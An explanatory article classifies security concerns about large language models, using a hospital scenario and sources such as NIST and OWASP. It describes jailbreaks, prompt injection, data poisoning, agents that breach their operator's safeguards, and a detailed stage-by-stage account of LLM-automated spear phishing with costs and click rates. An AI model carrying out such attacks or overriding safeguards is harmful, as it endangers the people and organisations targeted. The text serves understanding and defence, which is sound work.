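# Classifying security concerns about large language models

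## What a security concern about a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and then usually train further to follow instructions. The best-known product built on LLMs is ChatGPT. Organisations use LLMs to draft letters, write software, search documents and operate other programs, and each use has raised security questions. Some are about criminals using LLMs, some are about defenders using them, and others are about ways to attack an LLM or extract private data from it. Specialists disagree about whether an LLM's ordinary errors count as security concerns.

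Security, in its usual technical sense, means protecting assets against deliberate attack. An asset is anything of value, such as data, money, a service or the model itself. Many parts of an LLM are assets, and they appear at different stages of building and using it.

### How an LLM is built and connected

A hospital that wants an AI assistant to draft letters to patients and answer questions from doctors and nurses will almost certainly start from a model that another company has trained. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024), an account of a working group of security researchers, points out that the first round of training costs too much for most organisations.

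That first round is pretraining, and it runs mostly on text that the developer has scraped from the web. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to lower the average of −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens). The weights are a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Pretraining is so expensive that a thief may find it easier to steal the finished weights than to train a rival model, and Debar and colleagues add that the thief could alter the stolen copy to mount further attacks. Attackers can also poison the training text by publishing text that they want the model to learn from. There is so much other text that it is hard to damage the whole model this way, but a narrow attack on one subject remains feasible. Scraped text also contains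 names, email addresses and telephone numbers whose owners never offered them for training.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the steps with OpenAI's InstructGPT. People wrote ideal answers for the model to train on. People then compared alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushed the LLM towards answers that the second model scored highly. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers can try to get around those refusals. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

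The hospital also fine-tunes the model itself, on several years of letters to patients, so that new drafts match its house style. This puts the letters at risk in a second place, because some of their text may remain in the model's weights. An attacker can also reach the model through human raters and their ratings, and through ordinary users if the provider trains on their conversations. Debar and colleagues note that what an attacker inserts during training stays in the model, whereas a malicious prompt affects only the session unless the provider later trains on it. An attacker's options also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can modify published weights, but outsiders can do little more than send queries if the developer only sells access over the internet.

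When a doctor types a question, the software combines it with the conversation so far and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the hospital has written and that comes before every conversation. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and its continuation of the sequence is the answer. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this arrangement, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel and an attacker who controls some of the data can write instructions into it. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. The LLM version is called prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its user or operator. An attacker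 at this stage might want the system prompt, which can contain details the hospital wants to keep private, or the conversations, which contain a good deal of information about patients.

The assistant also needs facts that its training data doesn't contain, such as the current version of the hospital's drug list. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies them by searching a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adding those passages to the prompt. The document store is therefore worth attacking, because anyone who can edit one of the documents can put text into the model's input without a login to the assistant.

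Finally, the hospital connects the model to its email and appointment systems. The assistant is now an agent, meaning an LLM that can use tools such as email, a browser or a command line to take several steps towards a goal. It works in a loop. The model outputs a request, such as a mailbox search, then ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model produces its next request from the longer prompt. An attacker who can steer the model's output can use every account that the hospital has connected.

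Practitioners have become more worried about this last stage. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts produced the latest edition, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that "excessive agency", which means an LLM has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. Most of the other risks in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also fit fairly clearly into one stage, such as data and model poisoning in training and hidden context exposure in prompting. Misinformation, in seventh place, does not, since a model can produce a false answer even when every stage has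 gone as planned.

### Four events and the words for them

Suppose that four things happen at the hospital in the same month.

- (A) A criminal has an LLM write tailored emails to the staff, hoping that somebody will give away a password.
- (B) The hospital's security team has an LLM read its server logs for signs of a break-in.
- (C) The model that the hospital fine-tuned on patient letters recites a patient's telephone number.
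- (D) The hospital's assistant states a wrong dose, although nobody attacked it.

Security specialists use the word *asset* broadly. NIST's glossary gives nine definitions of it. One is "Anything that has value to a person or organization", and several others include people and reputation as well as hardware and data. The letters the hospital used for fine-tuning are an asset, and under the broader definitions the patient in event D is too.

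An adversary is a person or group that acts deliberately against an asset, like the criminal in event A who prompts an LLM for emails. NIST's definition also covers people who intend harm but have not yet acted.

A vulnerability is a weakness through which an asset can come to harm, such as the fine-tuned model's ability to reproduce a telephone number from its weights. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions. Some mention only weaknesses that somebody could exploit, while others add weaknesses that a person or an event may "accidentally trigger".

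A threat model states who the adversary is, what they want, and what they can see and do. In a threat model for the hospital's assistant, the adversary might be an outsider without a login who wants the agent to forward patient records, and who can email the staff but cannot see the weights or the system prompt. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* treats it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and defending sides. The details matter because a filter on incoming email might stop this outsider but would do nothing about an employee who can edit the drug list. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control the training data, the model, the queries sent to it, or the outside documents that end up in its input.

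The things an attack damages also have standard names. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* divides information security into three properties.

- Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". An assistant that shows one patient's letter to another patient breaks it.
- Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". An attacker who plants a false allergy in a document that the assistant retrieves breaks it.
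- Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Someone who floods the assistant with enormous prompts, until the doctors can get no answer, attacks it.

For LLMs, Vassilev and colleagues keep availability and integrity, replace confidentiality with privacy, and extend integrity to cover any attack that forces a system to work against its intended purpose. They also add a fourth aim, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. The asset under attack is harder to name for misuse enablement, because a stranger can jailbreak a public chatbot without reading or altering anyone's files, breaking only the developer's rule about what the product may be used for.

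### Why people call A, B and C security and argue about D

In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of guidelines then named the Cyber AI Profile. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, conducting AI-enabled cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks. A, B and C all fit within the draft under the single word "cybersecurity". NIST has since renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and held working sessions on it in April and May 2026.

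In all three events, somebody has an asset to protect from people with no right to it. The statutory definition of information security rests on the same idea, since it means protecting information and systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". The criminal's emails are an attempt at unauthorized access, and the security team reads the logs to catch such attempts. The recited telephone number is an unauthorized disclosure if the person at the keyboard had no right to it, even if this person asked an innocent question and never wanted the number. The statute's fairly narrow wording can therefore cover a case in which nobody intended harm. *Securing Large Language Models* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example very close to C, in which a user types in a woman's email address and the model returns her telephone number and street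 address from its training data. The survey classes this as data leakage, which it treats as a security and privacy risk.

Some writers use a narrower scope. Debar and colleagues concentrated on the vulnerability of LLMs to attack and set aside the use of LLMs to write malware or launch cyberattacks, a scope that would exclude most of what happens in A. They acknowledge that threat but leave it out on the grounds that an LLM mostly speeds up an attacker's work, as it does anyone else's. This is a decision about what to study, and it gives little reason to deny that A is a security matter for the hospital.

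Event D is different because nobody broke in or altered the drug list, and the nurse was entitled to ask about the dose. It is therefore hard to find the unauthorized act that the statutory definition requires. If a stranger had edited the drug list to produce the same wrong answer, the nurse would have seen the same number, but the hospital would have had a clear breach of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". Their exclusion is weak evidence about what "security" means in general, because their subject is adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks by definition.

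On the other side, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes a case nearly identical to D. A company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without ensuring that it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP calls this a "safety and security breakdown" that "did not require a malicious attacker". Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in the 2026 edition, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP counts it among the top threats by number of incidents.

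A list of problems for developers to fix isn't quite a definition of security, but OWASP has another reason to include false output. In a second scenario from the same entry, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names. Programmers who trust the recommendation install them. The model's tendency to make things up gives the attackers a way in, so a security team would want to know about it before anyone exploited it. This is a good reason for security teams to track false output, but a weaker reason to call the nurse's wrong dose a security event, since no adversary was involved in it.

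NIST's documents differ on whether inaccuracy is a security concern. Its taxonomy leaves inaccuracy out, but its slides on the Cyber AI Profile list "Unexpected or Inaccurate Results" among the challenges in protecting an organisation's AI. Abdali and colleagues also include factual inconsistency in their study of LLM security. They classify it as a risk of misuse, which fits event D poorly because nobody in that event misused anything.

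The clearest case for calling D a security concern comes from systems engineering. *System Security*, an article by Winstead, Chan and Willett in an online reference work for systems engineers, defines security as "freedom from those conditions that may lead to loss of assets". The conditions include unintentional as well as intentional adversity, and the assets include people, who are protected as long as they are not injured, ill or killed. By this definition, a wrong dose that injures a patient is a security failure even if there was no attacker. A power cut that stops a ventilator and a wet floor on which a nurse breaks a hip are also security failures, but most hospitals would not send either to the security team. The article itself lists safety as a separate discipline whose concerns overlap with those of security.

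So the disagreement is mostly about whether an unauthorized act is part of what the word means. The glossary does not settle it. Some of its definitions of vulnerability allow for accidents, as the broad reading does, but several of these require that the accident result in a "security incident" or violate the system's security policy, so readers cannot apply them without first answering the disputed question. NIST includes one definition without that condition, under which a vulnerability is any weakness that someone can exploit or trigger "to produce an adverse effect". By that definition, the assistant's tendency to state wrong doses is a vulnerability, even for a reader who would not call event D a security incident.

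## The four headings and how to sort a case

The hospital has to respond to all four events, and the right response depends largely on the LLM's role. In event A the criminal uses an LLM, in event B the security team uses one, and in event C the hospital's own model is the source of a leak. A common way to classify security concerns about LLMs uses these roles as its headings.

- Offensive misuse is the deliberate use of an LLM to harm someone else's assets. The model is the attacker's tool.
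- Defensive use is the use of an LLM to protect assets. The model is the defender's tool.
- An internal vulnerability is a weakness in the model, or in the software around it, that can expose data or let someone change the system's behaviour. The model is the target of an attack or the source of a leak.

The fourth heading, the line between safety and security, concerns whether the word "security" covers unintended harm or only deliberate attack. Unlike the role headings, it can apply to any case, including one that fits none of the roles.

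### Questions for sorting a case

Anyone sorting a case should first name the asset, its owner and the LLM in question, since one incident can involve two models with different roles. The next step is to ask all of the following questions, even after answering yes to one, because a case can belong under more than one heading.

1. Did somebody use the LLM on purpose to harm an asset that belongs to someone else? If so, the case is offensive misuse.
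2. Was somebody using the LLM to protect an asset against attack? If so, it is defensive use.
3. Did a weakness in the LLM or the software around it expose data, or let someone change what the system does? If so, it is an internal vulnerability.
4. Does the case involve an unauthorized act, whether real or feared? If not, people will disagree about whether it is a security matter at all, and the answer depends on where they draw the line between safety and security.

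In event A, the assets are the staff's passwords and everything those passwords open. The criminal deliberately used an LLM to get at them, so this is offensive misuse. The model did what its user asked, and it may run on a computer the hospital has no access to, so the hospital cannot fix it and has to protect its staff in other ways. If the criminal had to jailbreak a public chatbot to get the emails, there is also an internal vulnerability in the chatbot, which its developer would have to deal with.

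Event B is defensive use. It is a concern even when nothing has gone wrong, because the LLM might miss a break-in or raise so many false alarms that the team stops reading them. The unauthorized act here is the break-in the team fears.

Event C is an internal vulnerability because the fine-tuned model exposed a telephone number that had stayed in its weights. The disclosure was unauthorized, so the answer to the fourth question is also yes.

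For event D, the answer to every question is no. Nobody used the assistant to attack anything or to guard against an attack. The wrong dose exposed no data, and nobody had changed how the system behaves. D therefore has no role heading, and only the dispute about the word "security" remains. A reader who prefers the broadest definition of a vulnerability in NIST's glossary could widen the third question to include D. If a stranger had edited the drug list, the question would not need widening, because somebody would have changed the system's behaviour.

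### The Good, the Bad and the Ugly

The role headings match those of an early survey, *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar for papers on LLMs and security or privacy, and sorted the 281 they collected into "the Good", "the Bad" and "the Ugly". As far as they knew, no earlier survey had covered all three.

The Good consists of 83 papers on beneficial uses. Yao and colleagues divide them into papers on code security and papers on data security and privacy. The code papers cover the stages of a program's life, from writing and testing it to finding vulnerable or malicious code and repairing it. The data papers are about integrity, confidentiality, reliability (meaning accuracy) or traceability. Yao and colleagues put studies of log analysis, the task in event B, under integrity because unusual behaviour in a log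 can signal that someone is about to corrupt data.

The Bad consists of 54 papers on offensive uses, which the survey divides by the part of a computer system the attack reaches: hardware, operating system, software, network or user. User-level attacks are the largest group, with 32 papers by one of the survey's figures and 33 by another. They include misinformation, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), scientific misconduct and fraud. These levels are not easy to apply. Yao and colleagues treat phishing as a network-level attack but also mention targeted phishing under social engineering, so event A could go at either level.

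The Ugly is the largest group, with 144 papers on vulnerabilities and defences against them. Yao and colleagues separate weaknesses inherent in the model from those in the system around it. They sort defences by whether developers build them into the model's architecture, apply them during training, or apply them when the model is in use.

None of the survey's headings separates safety from security, so it lists some harms that involve no attacker among the attacks. It lists biased output as a vulnerability called "bias and unfairness exploitation", although a model can be biased without anybody exploiting it. Its entry on misinformation begins with people who rely too much on what LLMs write, which is a problem even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

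### Whether the counts show that LLMs do more good than harm

Yao and colleagues counted 83 papers that used LLMs to strengthen security and 54 that used them to attack it. They inferred from these counts that "LLMs contribute more positively than negatively to the security community".

This doesn't follow, because the number of papers on a subject measures how much researchers have studied it, and criminals rarely publish accounts of their attacks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack, and reportedly got into several devices with stolen passwords. An attack like that adds to the count of "bad" papers only if a researcher writes about it, and then it adds one paper regardless of how many people it hurt.

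The "good" papers also vary widely in how much benefit they showed. One study that Yao and colleagues discuss in that group found ChatGPT no better at spotting vulnerable code than a dummy classifier, a program that guesses without analysing the code. Another proposed ways to use LLMs against ransomware, mostly without testing them.

The comparison also leaves out the 144 papers on vulnerabilities. The survey's introduction describes the beneficial papers as the most numerous, which its own figures contradict. Adding the vulnerability papers to the harmful side, to get 198 against 83, would be just as bad an argument, because a paper that reports a vulnerability may lead to a fix, and some of the 144 are about defences.

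The survey has somewhat better evidence elsewhere, because it concerns performance. On how LLMs compare with existing methods in code security, Yao and colleagues report that 17 of 25 papers found the LLM-based method better and four found that it was not. But people who build a new tool are more likely to publish when it outperforms existing ones, and a comparison between two defensive tools doesn't show how much attackers have gained over the same period.

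A proper test would compare the harm that LLMs help defenders prevent with the extra harm they help attackers cause. The attackers' side is called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best alternative to it. Both sides are hard to measure, and GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing either the offensive or the defensive capabilities of generative AI. NIST is working on the problem, but its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, is a request for comments on a draft.

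The survey is also old for this purpose, since most of its papers date from 2023. Yao and colleagues noted that LLMs then had no direct access to operating systems or hardware, and warned that the threat could grow if that changed. GAO now lists as an emerging trend agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. Even if defenders were ahead in 2023, that would be weak evidence about who is ahead at the end of 2026.

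### Two later versions of the same idea

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has a similar three-part structure, but it is meant to help an organisation plan its work. It starts from a general NIST framework of cybersecurity outcomes and discusses what AI changes about each outcome in three "focus areas".

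Secure covers the AI systems an organisation uses, their suppliers and data, and the other systems they rely on. It includes every kind of AI, such as systems that forecast a restaurant's demand or balance a power grid's load. Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, for example to pick out the serious alerts from a large number, and the difficulties of doing so. Thwart covers resilience to attackers who use AI. According to Megas and colleagues, such attacks differ from others in their speed, their scale, how easily adversaries can launch them and how they adapt.

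Thwart covers responses to offensive misuse, such as what the hospital does about the criminal's actions in event A. The hospital might train its staff to check unexpected requests by telephone, which involves no AI on its side. It might also use an LLM to filter incoming mail for messages written by other LLMs, which would belong to Defend as well as Thwart.

NIST drew the focus areas as three overlapping circles, with "AI-aware cybersecurity" in the middle. Much of what Megas and colleagues say about how the areas relate describes work in one helping another. For example, when an organisation secures its AI systems well, its AI defences can better find threats to those systems. This isn't really overlap, since one activity can help another without being the same activity. The LLM in event B is a clearer example of overlap, because it defends the hospital and is also one of the AI systems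 the hospital has to secure.

Some readers of the draft apparently found this unclear too. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* includes among its themes clarifying the descriptions of the focus areas and how they relate. NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026. Its roadmap places the release after the spring working sessions but gives no date. No later draft seems to have come out by early December 2026.

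In *AI Security*, written after a conference on the subject, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) divided AI security into security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI. He wrote that researchers need to understand which one they are working on. He did not define the three, so any mapping onto other schemes is interpretation. NIST's slides support matching them, in order, to Secure ("Securing AI in the enterprise"), Defend ("Using AI to protect the enterprise") and Thwart ("Protecting the enterprise from AI").

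| Role of the model | Yao and colleagues | Megas and colleagues | Schneier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's tool (offensive misuse) | The Bad, 54 papers | Thwart | Security from AI |
| Defender's tool (defensive use) | The Good, 83 papers | Defend | Security with AI |
| Target or source of a leak (internal vulnerability) | The Ugly, 144 papers | Secure | Security of AI |
| No role heading (event D) | No group of its own | No focus area of its own | Perhaps security from AI |

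The schemes differ most in the last row. "Security from AI" could mean protection from people who attack with AI, as Thwart does. It could also mean protection from AI systems that do harm without an attacker, which would bring in event D. Megas and colleagues mention confident but incorrect answers among the risks of adopting AI. NIST's slides include an entry for inaccurate results, so a hospital that followed them would deal with event D under Secure.

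### Sorting by something other than role

Other schemes sort cases by when an attack happens, what the attacker wants, or what caused the harm, rather than by the model's role. Event C, the recited telephone number, is a useful test because it could have happened in two ways. A nurse might have got the number by accident while asking about something else, or an outsider might have queried the model repeatedly to find it.

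Under the role headings, both versions are internal vulnerabilities. From this, the hospital can tell that the problem is in its own system and that it should look for a fix there. It can't tell when the number got into the model or whether anyone was trying to get it.

Sorting by the stage of the model's life shows when each part of the leak happened. The telephone number went in during fine-tuning and came out when somebody used the model. The hospital can therefore act at two points, by removing telephone numbers from the letters before training or by filtering the model's answers afterwards. But the stage alone doesn't identify the harm. Someone who poisoned the letters to make the model recommend the wrong drug would also have attacked during fine-tuning, and the hospital would need quite different measures against that.

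In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by stage, type of AI system, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They determine the stage by when the attacker acts, so if an outsider extracted the telephone number by querying the finished model, the attack belongs to deployment even though the cause lies in training.

Their scheme for generative AI sorts cases mainly by the attacker's goal. If the outsider wanted the number, the goal was to compromise privacy, and the outsider needed only the ability to send queries. The hospital learns from this what it could lose and whom it has to keep out. If the nurse got the number by accident, there was no attacker, so a scheme based on attackers' goals has no natural place for the case, even though the same number leaked from the same weights.

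Sorting attacks by goal also fails to separate techniques. In Vassilev and colleagues' index, prompt injection has a single code but appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because an attacker can use it for any of these purposes. A security team that wants to know how to stop prompt injection would have to look in four places. The index also does not keep strictly to goals, since it has a heading for supply chain attacks, which are a route into the system.

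NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Vassilev and colleagues still arrange attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Another kind of scheme classifies risks by cause and intent. The AI Risk Repository, a public database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. It would list the nurse's accident as an unintentional outcome that an AI system caused after deployment, and the outsider's version as an intentional outcome that a human caused.

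This is the only one of these schemes with an obvious place for event D, which would be in the same category as the nurse's accident, so it is the most useful for comparing security problems with ordinary errors. However, it separates the two versions of event C, even though removing the number from the training letters would have prevented both. It also groups the accidental leak with the wrong dose, even though a hospital would respond to them very differently.

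The best scheme depends on what the hospital needs to decide. Role is a good way to divide the work, because the people who train staff against phishing are often not the people who fine-tune models. Once a case reaches the right people, they usually need to know the stage and the attacker's goal to choose a countermeasure.

### Whether the headings overlap or leave something out

A paper can belong under more than one role heading. The survey by Yao and colleagues counts each paper under only one, since 83, 54 and 144 add up to exactly 281, but its text places some papers under two. In one of these papers, researchers had ChatGPT write security tests for applications that depend on vulnerable software libraries, and the tests produced 24 successful attacks across 55 applications. Yao and colleagues discuss the paper as a beneficial use of LLMs for testing, and later cite it as an example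 of using LLMs to attack software.

Such a test can be either defensive use or offensive misuse. A developer who runs it on their own application is looking for holes to fix, while a stranger who runs it on the hospital's application is breaking in. The technique and the model's output could be the same for both, so whoever sorts the case has to find out whether the application's owner gave permission.

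Yao and colleagues also cite a study of Reddit profiles twice, once among the attacks, under social engineering, and once among the vulnerabilities of LLMs. The study found that LLMs could infer people's location, income and sex from their posts. The second placement is hard to defend by the sorting questions, because the attacker gives the model the posts that contain the clues, and the model needs no flaw to make the inference. If somebody does this to harm the people who wrote the posts, it is offensive misuse.

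Other overlaps are real, but many disappear if one sorts each step of an incident separately. When the criminal in event A jailbreaks a chatbot and then sends the emails, the jailbreak exploits an internal vulnerability and sending the emails is offensive misuse. The developer can act on the first step and the hospital on the second.

The headings are also not exhaustive. Event D fits none of them, and insecure code can also fall outside them. Suppose a programmer at the hospital uses an LLM to write software and accepts its code without noticing a security hole. The hole is in the new program, not in the LLM. Nobody used the LLM to attack or defend anything, the LLM leaked nothing, and nobody changed how it behaves.

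Yao and colleagues classify research on this problem as a beneficial use, under secure coding. They cite a study of 58 student programmers in which those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. This is evidence that the assistant they used added little risk, but not that it made their code more secure.

Agents can also cause harm that the role headings don't cover. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, when neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to. In such an incident, no attacker is using the agent as a tool, and no outsider has changed its behaviour.

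NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Attacks and misuse fit clearly under the role headings, but malfunctions and unintended actions fit only when they expose data or let somebody change the system's behaviour.

The list has no heading for failures without an attacker. Adding one would bring the list closer to complete, but it would also make event D a security concern by definition, and specialists disagree about whether it is one. Treating the line between safety and security as a separate question lets people who disagree about D still use the same headings for A, B and C.

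## Offensive misuse: automated phishing and intrusion

The emails to the hospital's staff in event A are offensive misuse because the criminal uses the model on purpose, the targeted passwords belong to someone else, and the model contributes to the attack. If the hospital sent the same emails to its own staff as a training exercise, nobody would be attacking another person's assets. If the criminal had a chatbot open but copied an old scam email word for word, the chatbot would have contributed nothing.

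Cases without a clear intention are harder to classify. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work for Claude's developer, Anthropic, imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) while experimenting with a coding agent. They want their scoring system to flag this because the code is dangerous whatever the user intended. The case becomes offensive misuse only when somebody decides to use the code against someone.

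Offensive misuse also differs from an attack on the model such as prompt injection, which makes the hospital's own assistant do something the hospital never wanted. In event A, the model does what its user wants. A criminal may need a jailbreak before a public chatbot will help, but developers have trouble stopping models from writing phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write anything resembling a phishing email would also refuse a lot of ordinary office work.

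### Why uplift needs a comparison

Uplift is how much more the model helps an attacker than the best alternative would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it similarly, as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and breaks it down into speed, scale and depth.

Suppose the criminal sends 100 LLM-written emails to the hospital and 10 people click on the link. We can't measure uplift without knowing what would have happened otherwise. If an old scam template would have got 4 clicks, the model has added 6. If the criminal could have got 24 clicks by writing each email by hand, using the model led to 14 fewer clicks but saved more than a day's work. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found roughly these click rates in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, so the choice of comparison matters in practice.

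The right comparison also depends on the attacker. A gang with fluent writers may gain little except time. Someone who doesn't speak the staff's language may have no good alternative, so the uplift could be large even if the model writes fairly mediocre emails.

### Phishing, stage by stage

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link, typing a password into a fake page or installing malicious software. Most phishing sends the same message to thousands of people. Spear phishing is tailored to one person or a small group. It used to take so much work that it made sense mainly for valuable targets, but LLMs can now do part of the work at every stage.

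The attacker starts by gathering facts about the target. Heiding and colleagues took about 23 minutes per person to do this by hand for four people. Their automated tool, which had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the web, produced an accurate and sufficient profile for 88% of targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it described somebody else.

An attacker may need only a few facts about a target to write a spear-phishing email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) analysed public Instagram posts from 200 users and concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person, because further posts add little. The emails their models wrote used only one or two facts about the target, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, and the models invented most of the other names and places.

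The attacker then needs a pretext, a made-up story that gives the recipient a reason to do what the attacker wants. A single email to the whole hospital needs a story that fits everybody, such as an expiring password. An LLM can choose a different story for each person, perhaps a conference for a cardiologist and a change of supplier for a pharmacist. Czybik and colleagues had a model pick the most suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and the model that wrote the email chose the topic. The choice can also go wrong. In a survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), *Engineered Persuasion*, one participant distrusted a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of the participant's job.

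Writing each email by hand took Heiding and colleagues another 10 minutes, bringing the total to about 34 minutes per target. Their tool did both jobs for about four cents. They also had a person check and correct the tool's emails, but three quarters of the text corrections changed only a word or so and may not have been necessary.

An LLM's fluency helps less with sending phishing emails. Spam filters learn to block internet domains that send a lot of suspicious mail, so the attacker has to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about a cent per email. But AI agents can take over this work. Anthropic describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents chose and registered domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

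Some scams also require a sustained conversation in the victim's language. Phishing experiments mostly omit this because they measure clicks on a single email. Anthropic's closest case is a covert attempt to recruit people in Syria, run by an operator in China who did not speak Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies, although it declined several of the most serious requests. The operator was not trying to steal passwords, but a long-running scam requires the same kind of drafting and translation.

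A password thief usually needs a fake login page. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, collected 200 attempts by 40 coding agents to copy a website from a picture of it. In their results, nine agents succeeded every time in producing a page that ran, and sixteen never did. None of the listed agents took longer than about 15 minutes, and the highest recorded cost was $1.70.

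Malloy and Tegawende also scored how closely each copy resembled the original, setting the best agent's score at 100%. Four of OpenAI's newer models scored between 54% and 100%, and no other model scored above 31%. The score is based on a comparison of pictures, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would have typed a password into the page.

### How cheaper messages bring in smaller targets

An attacker's expected profit from one message is p·V − c, where p is the probability that the message succeeds, V is the value of a success, and c is the cost of the message, including the sender's time. A message is worth sending if V is greater than c/p. If c falls to a tenth of what it was and p stays the same, targets worth a tenth as much become profitable.

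Heiding and colleagues give enough numbers to work this out. They split p into the probability that the recipient clicks and the probability that a click leads to money. In their experiment, about 54% of recipients clicked, both for emails written by human experts and for fully automated ones. Their middle estimate for the second probability is 2.35%, which makes p about 0.0127. They value a success at $136 and the sender's time at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour.

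| | Expert writes each email | LLM writes each email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per email, c | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| Expected profit when V is $136 | −$15.56 | $1.10 |
| Smallest V worth attacking, c/p | about $1,360 | about $50 |

If a thief could make $100 from a hospital porter's account, an email written by an expert would lose the thief about $16 on average, while an automated one would make about 64 cents. Automation therefore makes the porter a profitable target, even though neither the porter's behaviour nor the value of the account has changed.

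The weakest number here is the 2.35% conversion rate. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to money, so they borrowed the median rate from marketing, the share of people responding to legitimate businesses who go on to buy. At their low estimate of 0.6%, even the automated emails lose money if the sender's time is worth a US wage, though they still make a profit at the world average wage of $2.25 an hour. Automation does better than hand-writing under all the assumptions they tried, so that result is fairly robust. The claim that phishing is profitable is much less robust, especially because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

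The calculations above also exclude the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. To recover this, an attacker paying world average wages would have to target 2,832 people on the high estimate, 9,878 on the middle one and 45,860 on the low one. Targeting a hospital with 3,000 employees would therefore barely cover the cost even on the high estimate. But the attacker can reuse the tool on other hospitals, and coding agents have probably made it cheaper to build since that estimate was made.

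### Experiments on people

These figures come from a 2024 experiment first reported in a December preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and counted how many clicked on a link.

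- Of the control group, who received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 12% clicked.
- Of those who received an email by human experts, 54% clicked.
- Of those who received a fully automated email, mostly the work of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54% clicked.
- Of those who received an automated email that a person had checked, 56% clicked.

The model's phishing emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than spam. They had the same click rate as the experts' emails, but using the model saved about half an hour per target.

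The tie between the automated and expert emails is weak evidence that they work equally well. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, compared with about 38% (5 of 13) of those who got the other expert emails. The experts also tailored their emails less, sending people in many fields the same invitation to a research project.

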